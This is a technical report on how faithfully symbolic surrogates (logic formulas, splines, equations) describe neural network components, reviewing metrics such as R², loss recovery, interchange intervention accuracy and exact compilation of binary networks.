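# Faithfulness of symbolic distillations of neural network components

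## What is distilled, into what, and what it would mean to be faithful

Symbolic distillation rewrites part of a trained neural network as a short expression that a person can read. A researcher picks a part of the network, called the component, such as a neuron or a layer, records its inputs and outputs, and fits a logic formula, a spline or an equation to them. The trained network or component whose inputs and outputs are recorded is the teacher, and the fitted expression is its surrogate.

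Some people build surrogates to run faster than the original network, and for that purpose a close match in output is enough. Others want to read the surrogate to learn how the network computes its outputs. They need more than a close match, because two quite different calculations can give the same answers on every input tested. A surrogate is faithful if it also describes the calculation inside the network.

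### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each of its numerical inputs x₁, …, xₙ by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. With ReLU, the neuron's output is ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's final output fits the training data.

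A multilayer perceptron (MLP) stacks layers of such neurons, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its input. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain many small MLPs, one per block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write such an MLP as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The MLP multiplies the input vector h by a matrix of weights W₁, adds a list of biases b₁, and applies the nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result. It then multiplies by a second matrix W₂, which returns the vector to its original size, and adds the biases b₂.

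Written this way, the MLP is already an exact formula, but it is far too long to read, with millions of constants in even a small language model. Distillation produces a shorter formula that is usually only approximate.

### Three languages for a surrogate

Logic formulas combine true-or-false variables with operations such as AND, OR and NOT. With true as 1 and false as 0, two inputs have four combinations, and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 two-input gates. A logic formula has a value for every combination of binary inputs, but it has no value at 0.5 until we choose how to extend it. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, extend AND to the product a·b and exclusive-or to a + b − 2ab, treating a and b as probabilities of independent events. They note that there are other extensions, which agree on 0 and 1 but differ in between.

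A spline is a smooth curve made by dividing an interval into short stretches and joining low-degree polynomials, usually cubics, one for each stretch. In practice, one writes the curve as a weighted sum Σ cᵢBᵢ(x) of fixed bump-shaped functions, called B-splines, and fits the weights cᵢ. With enough pieces, a spline can follow almost any smooth curve. However, it covers only a bounded interval, and a reader has to plot its list of coefficients to see the curve's shape.

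Closed-form expressions are finite combinations of variables, constants and named operations such as +, ×, sin or exp. They can be very short, and most can be evaluated far from any data. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes their behaviour outside the fitted range as "clear (although not necessarily accurate)", a caveat that applies to the rest of this report.

### From component to formula

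*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the procedure for networks that model interacting particles. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turns it into a software package that can wrap any component written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

Distillation begins with choosing a component. Small components are much easier to distill because the number of possible formulas grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Distilling components separately also shrinks the search. If a network computes one function of another, and each has a billion candidates, searching for both together involves a billion times a billion combinations, while searching for each separately involves two billion candidates in total. This reduction depends on the network having cleanly separated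 parts. As Tan and colleagues note, a network may spread one underlying function over several entangled components, in which case a formula for any one of them describes only part of that function.

Next, the researcher runs sample data through the network and records the component's inputs and outputs. The search uses only these records, so if no recorded input exceeds 1, they don't constrain the formula for inputs above 1.

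The next step is symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants. Ordinary regression fixes the form in advance, as a straight line for instance, and fits only the constants. SymTorch runs this search with PySR, a package introduced in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023). PySR imitates evolution, starting with several populations of random expressions and selecting for accuracy and brevity. It copies the selected expressions with small mutations, such as an extra operation or a missing term, sometimes swaps parts between pairs of expressions, and tunes the constants along the way. It measures complexity by counting the nodes of the expression written as a tree, so x₁·x₂ has three nodes (two variables and a multiplication). A component with several outputs gets a separate formula for each.

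The search returns the most accurate expression it found at each complexity. From these comes the Pareto front, which *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) defines as the expressions that no other candidate beats on both complexity and error. Somebody still has to pick one. PySR scores each expression on the front against its shorter neighbour:

score = −log(error / neighbour's error) / (nodes added)

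Suppose the front holds a one-node expression with error 1, a three-node expression with error 0.1 and a nine-node expression with error 0.09. The three-node expression scores about 1.15 and the nine-node one about 0.02, so the rule selects the three-node expression, although it fits slightly worse than the nine-node one. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a stricter version that considers only expressions whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest. It selects the same expression here.

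The choice of formula from the front can change what a reader concludes. Tan and colleagues gave three-digit additions to a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and distilled its answers. The plain sum x₀ + x₁ was on the front, but a longer formula with odd correction terms scored better, which they take as a sign of small systematic errors in the model. A reader who saw only the plain sum would have concluded that the model adds correctly.

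The last step, which is optional, is to put the formula back into the network in the component's place. This is a harder test than the fit, because an error that looks small at the component may grow through later layers. The test is valid only if nothing else changes. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the constants of their formulas to the original training data after the swap, and SymTorch lets the rest of the network keep training around the formula. Both steps can improve predictions, but they also pull the result away from the teacher, so a good score afterwards is weak evidence about the original component.

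### Networks with readable parts

Two kinds of network have parts that are already close to a symbolic language. Either kind can serve as the teacher, or as the surrogate for another network.

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the modern Kolmogorov-Arnold network. It is named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold's theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain is a finite composition of one-variable functions and addition. An MLP has a number on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function at each neuron, whereas a KAN has a learned one-variable function, called an edge function, on each connection, and its nodes only add. Node j in the next layer computes φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + …, where each φ is a spline plus a scaled copy of a fixed smooth curve. Since an edge function has one input, anyone can plot it, see that it resembles a sine or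 a parabola, and replace it with one. This replacement is a small symbolic distillation, with the learned curve as teacher. The spline is defined on a bounded grid, which the training program keeps moving to follow the spline's inputs.

Logic-gate networks consist of two-input gates. In the original design of Petersen and colleagues, the wiring is random and fixed, and training determines which of the 16 possible gates goes at each node. Gates are discrete, but gradient descent requires differentiable functions, so during training each node outputs a weighted average of real-valued versions of all 16 gates. Afterwards each node keeps only its most probable gate. The resulting change in performance is called the discretization gap, which Petersen and colleagues put below 0.1% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The finished circuit is a logic formula, though with tens of thousands of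 gates per layer it may be no easier to read than an MLP. Each gate also depends on few inputs, at most 64 for an output gate six layers deep, according to *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025).

### Four things a surrogate may match

Matching the teacher's outputs on the fitting data is the least a surrogate must do, and the easiest. It is also what the search optimises. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural work, which studies a model through input-output pairs from a finite test set, from mechanistic work, which examines the computations between input and output.

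Matching the teacher's outputs everywhere, or throughout some stated region, is a much stronger requirement. A finite sample cannot establish such a match. That takes a proof, or a bound from a program that analyzes whole sets of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this approach for the small readable networks that researchers fit to the layers of language models. They call such a network faithful if its output stays within a sufficiently small distance δ of the original layer's output at every point of a continuous set. This definition still concerns only output agreement, which is often all that "faithful" means in the literature.

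Two calculations can give the same output for every input and still take different steps. For any real numbers, min(x₁, x₂) equals both x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both expressions give 1, but the ReLU term is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Setting that term to 0 changes the first expression's output to 3 and leaves the second's at 1. This intervention distinguishes the two calculations, which comparing their ordinary outputs cannot do. A surrogate has mechanistic faithfulness if it reaches its output by the same intermediate steps as its teacher.

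McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, check an internal state. One of their networks reverses lists of letters. An encoder turns the list into a single vector, and a decoder turns that vector into the reversed list. They replaced the encoder with a closed-form equation that assigns a vector to every letter and every position, combines each letter with its position, and adds up the results. Across their networks, such swaps changed behaviour little or not at all. For a sentence about a clever doctor helping a lawyer, they also edited a network's internal vectors to attach "clever" to the lawyer instead, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. These results are good evidence about what the vectors contain and what later parts of the network use. They don't show how the encoder builds its vector, because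 the equation replaced that whole process at once.

Whether a value is an output or an intermediate step depends on the size of the component. A neuron's output is an intermediate step of its layer, and a layer's output is an intermediate step of the network. We would learn a good deal about how the network computes from close agreement at every neuron, but very little from equally close agreement at the final output.

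A surrogate can also be compared with the truth that the teacher learned to predict, and it can match that truth better than the teacher does. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network to predict how much matter surrounds clumps of dark matter in a simulation, holding back the densest fifth of the cases. On the training data, the network's average error was 0.0634 and the extracted formula's was 0.0811. On the held-back cases, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.0892. This helps a cosmologist who wants accurate predictions, but the formula described the network badly on those cases, since the two errors could not differ so much if the formula were predicting the network's outputs.

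In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) report something similar for logic-gate networks with learned wiring. They trained these networks to match both an MLP teacher's outputs and the correct labels, and judged them by their accuracy on the labels. Some were more accurate than the teacher, so they must disagree with it on some inputs.

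A formula can also be faithful to the network but wrong about the world. Tan and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on transformers that predicted planetary motion accurately. Symbolic regression on the predictions gave force laws that varied from sample to sample and were not Newton's. A physicist would reject those formulas, but they may still correctly describe what the transformers had learned.

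### One gate, three formulas

The problem appears even in a single neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). On binary inputs, this function is equal to AND, the product of the inputs, and their minimum.

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁·x₂ | min(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
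| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 4 | 2 |

If the record holds only the four binary inputs, all three formulas fit it perfectly, and the preference for short expressions favors the wrong ones. The product and the minimum have three nodes each, while the neuron's own formula has six. SymTorch's default operations include addition and multiplication but neither ReLU nor the minimum, so with those settings it would probably return x₁·x₂, with zero error.

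More data may not help distinguish the three formulas, because they agree along the entire edge of the unit square. If one input is 0, they all give 0, and if one input is 1, they all return the other input. No number of points on the edge can identify which formula the neuron uses, but one point from the middle of the square can.

If the rest of the network only ever sends this neuron zeros and ones, the choice of formula makes no difference to any output. But then the reader hardly needs a formula, since a four-row table would do. People want a formula so they can predict the network's behavior on untested inputs or make a claim about all inputs, such as that some output never exceeds a limit. Barez and colleagues write that analyzing the mechanism becomes necessary, among other cases, when safety guarantees must hold beyond the tested inputs. A reader who trusted x₁·x₂ would expect an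 output of 16 at (4, 4), where the neuron gives 7.

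## How faithfulness is measured

### Agreement on held-out data

The simplest test of a surrogate uses inputs that the researcher set aside before fitting it. Write t(x) for the teacher's output and s(x) for the surrogate's. If the outputs are categories, such as true and false, the usual score over N held-out inputs is the agreement rate:

agreement = (number of inputs with s(x) = t(x)) / N

For numerical outputs, researchers usually report R², which compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the teacher's output:

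R² = 1 − Σ(t(x) − s(x))² / Σ(t(x) − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the teacher's average output. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, a surrogate that always returns t̄ has an R² of 0, and anything worse has a negative R².

Suppose a neuron follows a short formula except on one input in a thousand, where it follows a special rule. A surrogate that omits the rule agrees with the neuron 99.9% of the time. A random held-out set of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no special inputs, in which case the measured agreement is 100%. The researcher would need about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one. The rule may be the only interesting thing about the neuron. If the neuron outputs 1 for a word that appears in one input in a thousand and 0 for everything else, the formula "always 0" also scores 99.9%.

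R² reveals the flaw in that last formula, which scores about 0. But the score depends on how far an omitted rule moves the output as well as on how often the rule applies. Suppose the neuron outputs its input, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except on the special inputs. If it outputs 0 on those, the surrogate s(x) = x has an R² of 0.996. If it outputs 10 on them, the R² falls to 0.48, even though the surrogate omits a rule for the same inputs in both cases.

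The same surrogate can also score well on one measure of agreement and poorly on another. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, fitted linear formulas to DR-CAML, a neural network that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They fitted one formula for each of 8,922 codes, using word counts to predict the network's log probability for that code. On held-out summaries, the formulas' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's. Their AUC, which measures how well they ranked the codes the network assigned above the others, was 0.995 out of 1. But when a fixed cut-off turned the formulas' outputs into yes-or-no decisions, their F1 score for matching the network's decisions, averaged over codes, was only 0.05 out of 1, probably partly because the outputs are not true probabilities.

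Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that the formulas are "quite faithful". They judge faithfulness only by outputs, and would call a formula perfectly faithful if its outputs on held-out data were identical to the network's. However well the outputs agree, the formulas cannot follow the network's steps, because DR-CAML reads short runs of neighbouring words, while the formulas use word counts, which discard word order.

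### Faithful or merely plausible

The same paper uses Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reaches its prediction, while a plausible one makes sense to a domain expert. A complete list of a network's weights is faithful, but no doctor could use it. A summary in plain English may be plausible but unrelated to the network's calculation.

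Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured plausibility separately, using a classifier in place of a clinician to rate the short passages that each model selected to explain its predictions. The linear formulas scored 65 out of 99, and DR-CAML, their teacher, scored 48. The formulas' explanations were therefore more plausible than DR-CAML's, but this is not evidence that they were faithful to DR-CAML.

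Faithfulness and plausibility are especially easy to confuse in symbolic distillation, because the search favors short formulas and people find short formulas plausible. A physicist who extracts an inverse-square law from a network will be tempted to stop testing. As a modest safeguard, Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that a surrogate agrees with the teacher on a high-stakes prediction before using it to explain that prediction. If the surrogate omits a rule, this check would catch the omission in cases where the rule applies.

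### Putting the surrogate into the network

A replacement test measures how much the surrogate's errors matter to the rest of the network. For language models, the usual score is the loss, which is the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 10.

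A surrogate can raise a model's perplexity only slightly and still miss most of what the original layer contributes. Suppose the perplexity is 10.0 with the original layer, 10.4 with the surrogate, and 10.6 with the layer skipped. The surrogate raises perplexity by only 4% over the original model. But compared with skipping the layer, the original lowers perplexity by 0.6 and the surrogate by 0.2, so the surrogate recovers only a third of the layer's contribution. Skipping a layer can have this small an effect in a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running vector. Without the layer, that vector passes on unchanged, and the later layers may still work well.

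Barez and colleagues give the general formula, which they call loss recovery:

loss recovery = (L_skipped − L_surrogate) / (L_skipped − L_original)

L is the loss in each condition. Using the perplexities gives (10.6 − 10.4) / (10.6 − 10.0) = 1/3, and using their logarithms gives almost the same result. Without the skip baseline, any replacement for a layer looks better the less that layer contributes. Even a surrogate that always outputs zero would seem to preserve most of the model's performance.

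Researchers sometimes use other baselines, such as the layer's average output or random noise with similar statistics. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If replacing the layer with its average output gave a perplexity of 10.3, our surrogate would be worse than a constant, and its recovery against that baseline would be −1/3. The ratio also becomes unstable when the layer contributes almost nothing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

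An unfaithful surrogate can still achieve full recovery. Errors in part of the component's output don't reduce recovery if later layers don't use that part. Nor do errors on inputs that the component never receives. For example, x₁·x₂ can replace a ReLU neuron that receives only zeros and ones, even though the two functions differ on other inputs. If the surrogate misses a special rule that applies to one token in a thousand, the average over all tokens will usually change little.

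Another weakness of loss is that it compares the altered network's predictions with the text, not with the original network's predictions. A surrogate can raise the probability of the correct token in some places and lower it in others, leaving the average loss unchanged. The discretization gap of a logic-gate network can hide disagreements in the same way, because it too measures a change in performance. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two networks' predictions directly, for example with the KL divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and altered networks give to each possible next token y. The sum is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

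### Agreement on shifted inputs

Held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the fitting data. For a harder test, researchers compute agreement or R² on deliberately shifted inputs, such as larger numbers or unusual combinations, and report the drop from the ordinary held-out score. Comparing slopes as well as values, as in Jacobian matching, also makes a coincidental match less likely.

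A surrogate that passes a test on shifted inputs has matched the teacher on that sample, but may not match it elsewhere. A researcher who doesn't know what triggers a special rule may not shift the inputs in the direction that would reveal it. No shift can distinguish the two earlier expressions for min(x₁, x₂), x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), because they are equal for every input.

Any measure that uses only a component's inputs and outputs gives a surrogate the same score against two teachers with identical outputs, even if they compute those outputs differently. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Causal Abstraction* about LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically. Its inventors present this as an advantage, but it also means that the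 explanations carry no information about what happens between input and output.

### Interchange interventions

To compare intermediate steps, a researcher has to change one and observe the effect on the output. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the teacher on a source input and records an internal value. They then run the teacher on a base input, replacing the same internal value with the recorded one. They make the corresponding swap in the surrogate and check whether its output matches the teacher's.

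Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn this into a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of base-source pairs with matching outputs after the swap) / (number of pairs)

When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the score on those pairs is the ordinary agreement rate.

Their example is a tiny network that computes AND. From inputs of 0 or 1, it computes two internal values:

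h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. Only the input (1, 1) gives a sum that high (1.05), so the network agrees with the formula x₁ AND x₂ on all four inputs. If the formula also describes the network's steps, h₁ should correspond to x₁ and h₂ to x₂.

If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying h₁ from the source into the base gives h₁ = 0.45, while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.5. The total is 0.95, so the network outputs false. In the formula, the same swap makes both variables 1, so the output is true. With four possible bases, four possible sources and two internal values, there are 32 swaps. The network and the formula disagree on six of them, an accuracy of 81.25%. The network needs the small cross-terms because the total does not exceed 1 unless both inputs contribute to both values.

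Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one more step, this time to match the formula's output after a swap. This changed the weights slightly and raised the accuracy to 100%, but the outputs on the four ordinary inputs stayed the same. AND described the steps of the new network but not those of the old one, a difference that comparing the two networks' truth tables could not have revealed.

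Even the score of 81.25% makes the formula look more faithful than it is. The old network outputs true after only two of the 32 swaps, so a formula that is always false would score 93.75%. AND gives true after eight of the swaps, and the network agrees on two of those. Interchange accuracy therefore needs a baseline as much as loss does. This matters because researchers often treat the score as a direct measure of faithfulness, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets a score of 100% as meaning that the simple model describes the network exactly, and a lower score as meaning that it does so approximately.

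This test can also miss rare rules. The number of pairs is the square of the number of inputs, so researchers test a random sample of pairs for all but the smallest networks. If one input in a thousand triggers a special rule, only about two pairs in a thousand include such an input.

It can also be hard to know which internal value to copy, because a network may not keep each variable in its own neuron. In one example from Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction*, two neurons hold x₁cos 20° + x₂sin 20° and x₂cos 20° − x₁sin 20°. Rotating the pair by 20° recovers x₁ and x₂. Researchers therefore use a program to search for a rotation under which the swaps produce the outputs the symbolic model predicts. They make each swap in the rotated coordinates and then rotate back.

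If this search is too flexible, it can produce a high score that reflects the map it finds rather than the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that may use any reversible map, and not just a rotation, can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on a task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

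Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, closes the loophole but assumes that networks store their variables linearly, and growing evidence suggests that some do not. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, but they found that simpler maps became sufficient as a model trained. A high score with a simple map is therefore much better evidence than the same score with a complicated one, and anyone reporting the accuracy should also report the map.

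### Recovering a known formula

In a known-answer test, the researcher chooses a formula, generates data from it, trains a network on the data, and distills the network to see whether this recovers the formula. The score is the recovery rate, the share of trials in which the result is algebraically equivalent to the chosen formula. This tests a distillation method in general, not any particular surrogate.

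The researcher knows which formula produced the data, but not what the network learned from them. A ReLU network can approximate x₁·x₂ with a piecewise linear function. Symbolic regression on its outputs may still return x₁·x₂, because the product is short and fits closely. This counts as a success in the test, even though the formula describes the data rather than the network's computation.

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) analyzes a case in which a neural network reads two handwritten bits and passes them to a program that computes exclusive-or. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the final answer is always right even though the intermediate symbols are always wrong. A system for adding handwritten digits can likewise read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still output 8. The paper shows that for some programs,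 including exclusive-or, training on final answers alone can never guarantee the correct intermediate symbols.

A system that misreads the digits 3 and 5 as two 4s still gets the right sum, but changing a later step can reveal the error. If the researcher replaces the addition with subtraction, a system that reads the digits correctly outputs −2, and one that reads two 4s outputs 0. Known-answer tests are most informative on networks whose weights were set by hand, because the researcher then knows the steps as well as the formula. A method that succeeds on these networks may still fail on trained ones.

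### When a simple model describes a complex one

Interchange interventions come from a general theory called causal abstraction, which defines what it is for a simple model to describe a complex one. It treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a function that determines each variable from others. An alignment matches each variable of the simple model with a group of variables in the complex one, and includes a rule τ for translating their values. Variables outside every group drop out of the description. The simple model is an abstraction of the complex one if, for every intervention i that the alignment can translate,

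τ(result of i in the complex model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

where ω(i) is the translated intervention. In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. As *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains, this guarantees that each step of the simple model faithfully represents what the matching part of the complex model does.

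*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a network of nine ReLU neurons and four binary inputs. The network determines whether the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) are alike, meaning that both contain equal bits or both contain unequal bits. The simple model sets B₁ to true if x₁ = x₂, sets B₂ to true if x₃ = x₄, and outputs true if B₁ = B₂.

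In the network, B₁ corresponds to the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and it is true when their outputs are equal. B₂ corresponds to a similar pair. Four second-layer neurons correspond to nothing in the simple model. The simple model leaves out nearly half of the network, but it is accurate about everything it includes. Copying the outputs of the first pair of neurons from one run to another always changes the network's answer exactly as copying B₁ changes the simple model's.

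Trained networks rarely fit a simple model this well, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate versions. A score then depends on how the researcher measures the distance between two results, which interventions they sample, and how they summarize the distances. If a rule affects one input in a thousand, the average distance may be tiny while the maximum is large. Geiger and colleagues let these choices depend on the application, and note that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input but not others.

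### Does "the same mechanism" depend on the level of description?

Someone has to choose the alignment, and Barez and colleagues point out that the choice of level is partly subjective. One could therefore object that mechanistic faithfulness depends on who is judging it. If we describe a network only as an input that causes an output, every surrogate with the right outputs has the same mechanism as the network, but if we insist on matching every weight and neuron, only the network itself qualifies.

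Two descriptions with the same number of variables can also disagree. In the example of the two pairs, we could replace B₂ with a variable D₂ that equals the final answer. This loses no information, since B₁ and B₂ together determine D₂, and B₁ and D₂ together determine B₂. But the last step now copies D₂ instead of comparing two results.

Geiger and colleagues reply that a computation can have several true descriptions at different levels. For example, a program that trains a network with the Adam algorithm is also running stochastic gradient descent, because Adam is one version of that method. The two descriptions of the pairs are also compatible, because they make the same predictions once we translate the interventions along with the variables. Changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed is a different experiment from changing B₁ while holding D₂ fixed.

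It makes little sense to ask whether a surrogate is mechanistically faithful before specifying which internal values its variables stand for and which interventions count. Once these are fixed, the answer no longer depends on anyone's preferences. Under the same alignment, AND scored 81.25% on one network and 100% on another.

This reply is convincing only if there are limits on the alignment. Philosophers noticed long before language models that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Requiring the causes and effects to match rules out many of these trivial cases, but Sutter and colleagues showed with randomly weighted models that some remain. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best guide to which mappings to allow. A researcher could fit the alignment on some inputs and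 then test whether it predicts the results of swaps on others.

Symbolic regression returns a formula without an alignment between its terms and parts of the network. If the formula for a layer is sin(x₁·x₂) + x₃, the search doesn't show where the layer represents x₁·x₂, or whether it does at all. Until a researcher proposes a location and tests it, the formula describes only the layer's output.

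### The proxy fidelity problem

The "proxy fidelity problem," as Barez and colleagues call it, is the problem of telling whether a readable stand-in has learned the original model's mechanisms or only reproduces its behavior. They are mainly concerned with small networks that reconstruct a language model's internal values from a few active features at a time, but the same problem arises for formulas. A stand-in may have extra mechanisms or be missing some of the original's, so researchers who find no deceptive mechanism in the stand-in can't conclude that the original has none.

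Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions as a remedy, both for testing stand-ins and for training better ones. They also hope for a theorem that limits how much the internal computations can differ at a given level of reconstruction error. Such a limit cannot follow from the error alone, because the two expressions for min(x₁, x₂) are always equal, yet their ReLU terms differ by |x₁ − x₂|, which can be arbitrarily large. The theorem would need further assumptions, perhaps about the size of the network or its weights.

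### What each measure can and cannot show

| Measure | What a good score shows | What it cannot show | Unfaithful surrogate that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate on held-out data | Outputs usually match on familiar inputs | Whether rare cases or steps match | "Always 0" for a neuron that detects one rare word |
| R² on held-out data | Numerical errors are small relative to the variation in the teacher's output | Whether rare cases with small errors, or steps, match | A formula that omits a rare rule with a small effect |
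| Loss recovery in a replacement test | The surrogate does most of what the component does for the network's performance | Whether individual predictions or steps match | x₁·x₂ for a ReLU neuron that receives only zeros and ones |
| Agreement on shifted inputs | The match extends to the new inputs tested | Whether it extends further, or whether steps match | Either expression for min(x₁, x₂), when the teacher uses the other |
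| Interchange intervention accuracy | The chosen internal values have the same effects as the surrogate's variables | Whether untested swaps, or steps outside the alignment, match | Any algorithm, if the alignment map is flexible enough |
| Recovery of a known formula | The method can find the formula behind the data | Whether the network used that formula | x₁·x₂ for a network that approximates it with flat pieces |

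## Translations that are exact by proof

For some kinds of network, researchers can derive a surrogate from the weights and prove that it gives the teacher's output for every input in a stated domain.

### Compiling a neuron

Suppose a neuron receives only zeros and ones, and has a step function in place of ReLU, so that it outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron is a Boolean function. Take one that outputs 1 when

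2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

If x₁ = 1, the sum reaches 2 whatever the other inputs are. If x₁ = 0, it reaches 2 only when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The neuron therefore computes x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃).

The truth table of a neuron with hundreds of inputs is too large to write out, but a program can follow the same reasoning by fixing one input at a time and tracking how much of the threshold remains. Partial assignments that leave the same remainder can share the rest of the diagram. Whole-number weights allow few different remainders, so the diagram stays fairly small. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on the order of nW nodes for n inputs, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold (6 in the example). For arbitrary real weights, the paper's bound is on the order of 2^(n/2), which is 2¹²⁸ for 256 inputs.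 Compiling a neuron is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

Rounding the weights to a fixed number of digits and rescaling them gives whole numbers, but the translation is then exact only for the rounded neuron. Shi and colleagues tried this on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits the program ran out of memory in all ten trials.

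Compiling a neuron into a logical formula discards any detail of its weights and threshold that doesn't affect its output on binary inputs. A neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 and one that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1 compile to the same formula, which requires A or B when C is 0 and both when C is 1. The two neurons can still differ on non-binary inputs. At A = 0.6 and B = C = 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

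### Compiling a whole network

In a network of step neurons, every layer passes zeros and ones to the next. Shi and colleagues compile each neuron separately into a circuit block and connect the blocks in the same way as the neurons. Each block matches its neuron on every combination of binary inputs, including combinations that never occur when the network runs normally. Forcing a neuron's output to 0 or 1 therefore has the same effect as forcing its block's output to that value. The circuit is provably mechanistically faithful at the level of whole neurons, but it is not faithful inside a neuron, because the neuron adds up weighted inputs while the block tests them one by one.

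Many useful questions about such a circuit are still hard to answer, such as how many inputs make it output 1. Shi and colleagues therefore compile the circuit into a Sentential Decision Diagram, a circuit with restrictions on its gates that let a program count those inputs in time proportional to the diagram's size. They build the diagram gate by gate from the inputs upward. Combining two diagrams takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a long series of combinations can take exponential time.

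They tested this on small convolutional networks, which slide the same few filters across an image. The images were handwritten digits of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. They trained the networks with smooth activations and then replaced those with step functions, so the circuits are exact for the altered networks. The network that distinguished 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

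That is far too large for a person to read, but a program can query it. For one image of a 0, the query found three white pixels that guarantee the answer "0" however the other 253 pixels are set. This guarantee covers 2²⁵³ images, too many to test. Shi and colleagues then set the other pixels to make an image that looks like a 1, which the network still classifies as a 0.

They also compiled two networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 2, with the same architecture but different random seeds. Their test accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%. Across all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, it took an average of 11.77 pixel flips to change the more accurate network's answer, compared with 3.62 for the other. The more fragile network also had the smaller diagram, with 203 nodes compared with 1,298.

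The second compilation does not preserve the network's inner steps. In the network for 0 and 1, the final diagram does not depend on the output of one of the second-layer filters. The network still computes that output for every image, but the diagram represents only the network's answer, which that output never affects.

Two calculations can agree exactly even if they have almost nothing in common. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a classifier that uses three medical tests to decide whether a patient is pregnant. It computes a probability from the results and answers yes if the probability is at least 0.90. A small decision graph, which only checks test results one after another, gives the same answer for all eight possible combinations of results. However, the graph does not describe the classifier's steps, because it leaves out the probability calculation.

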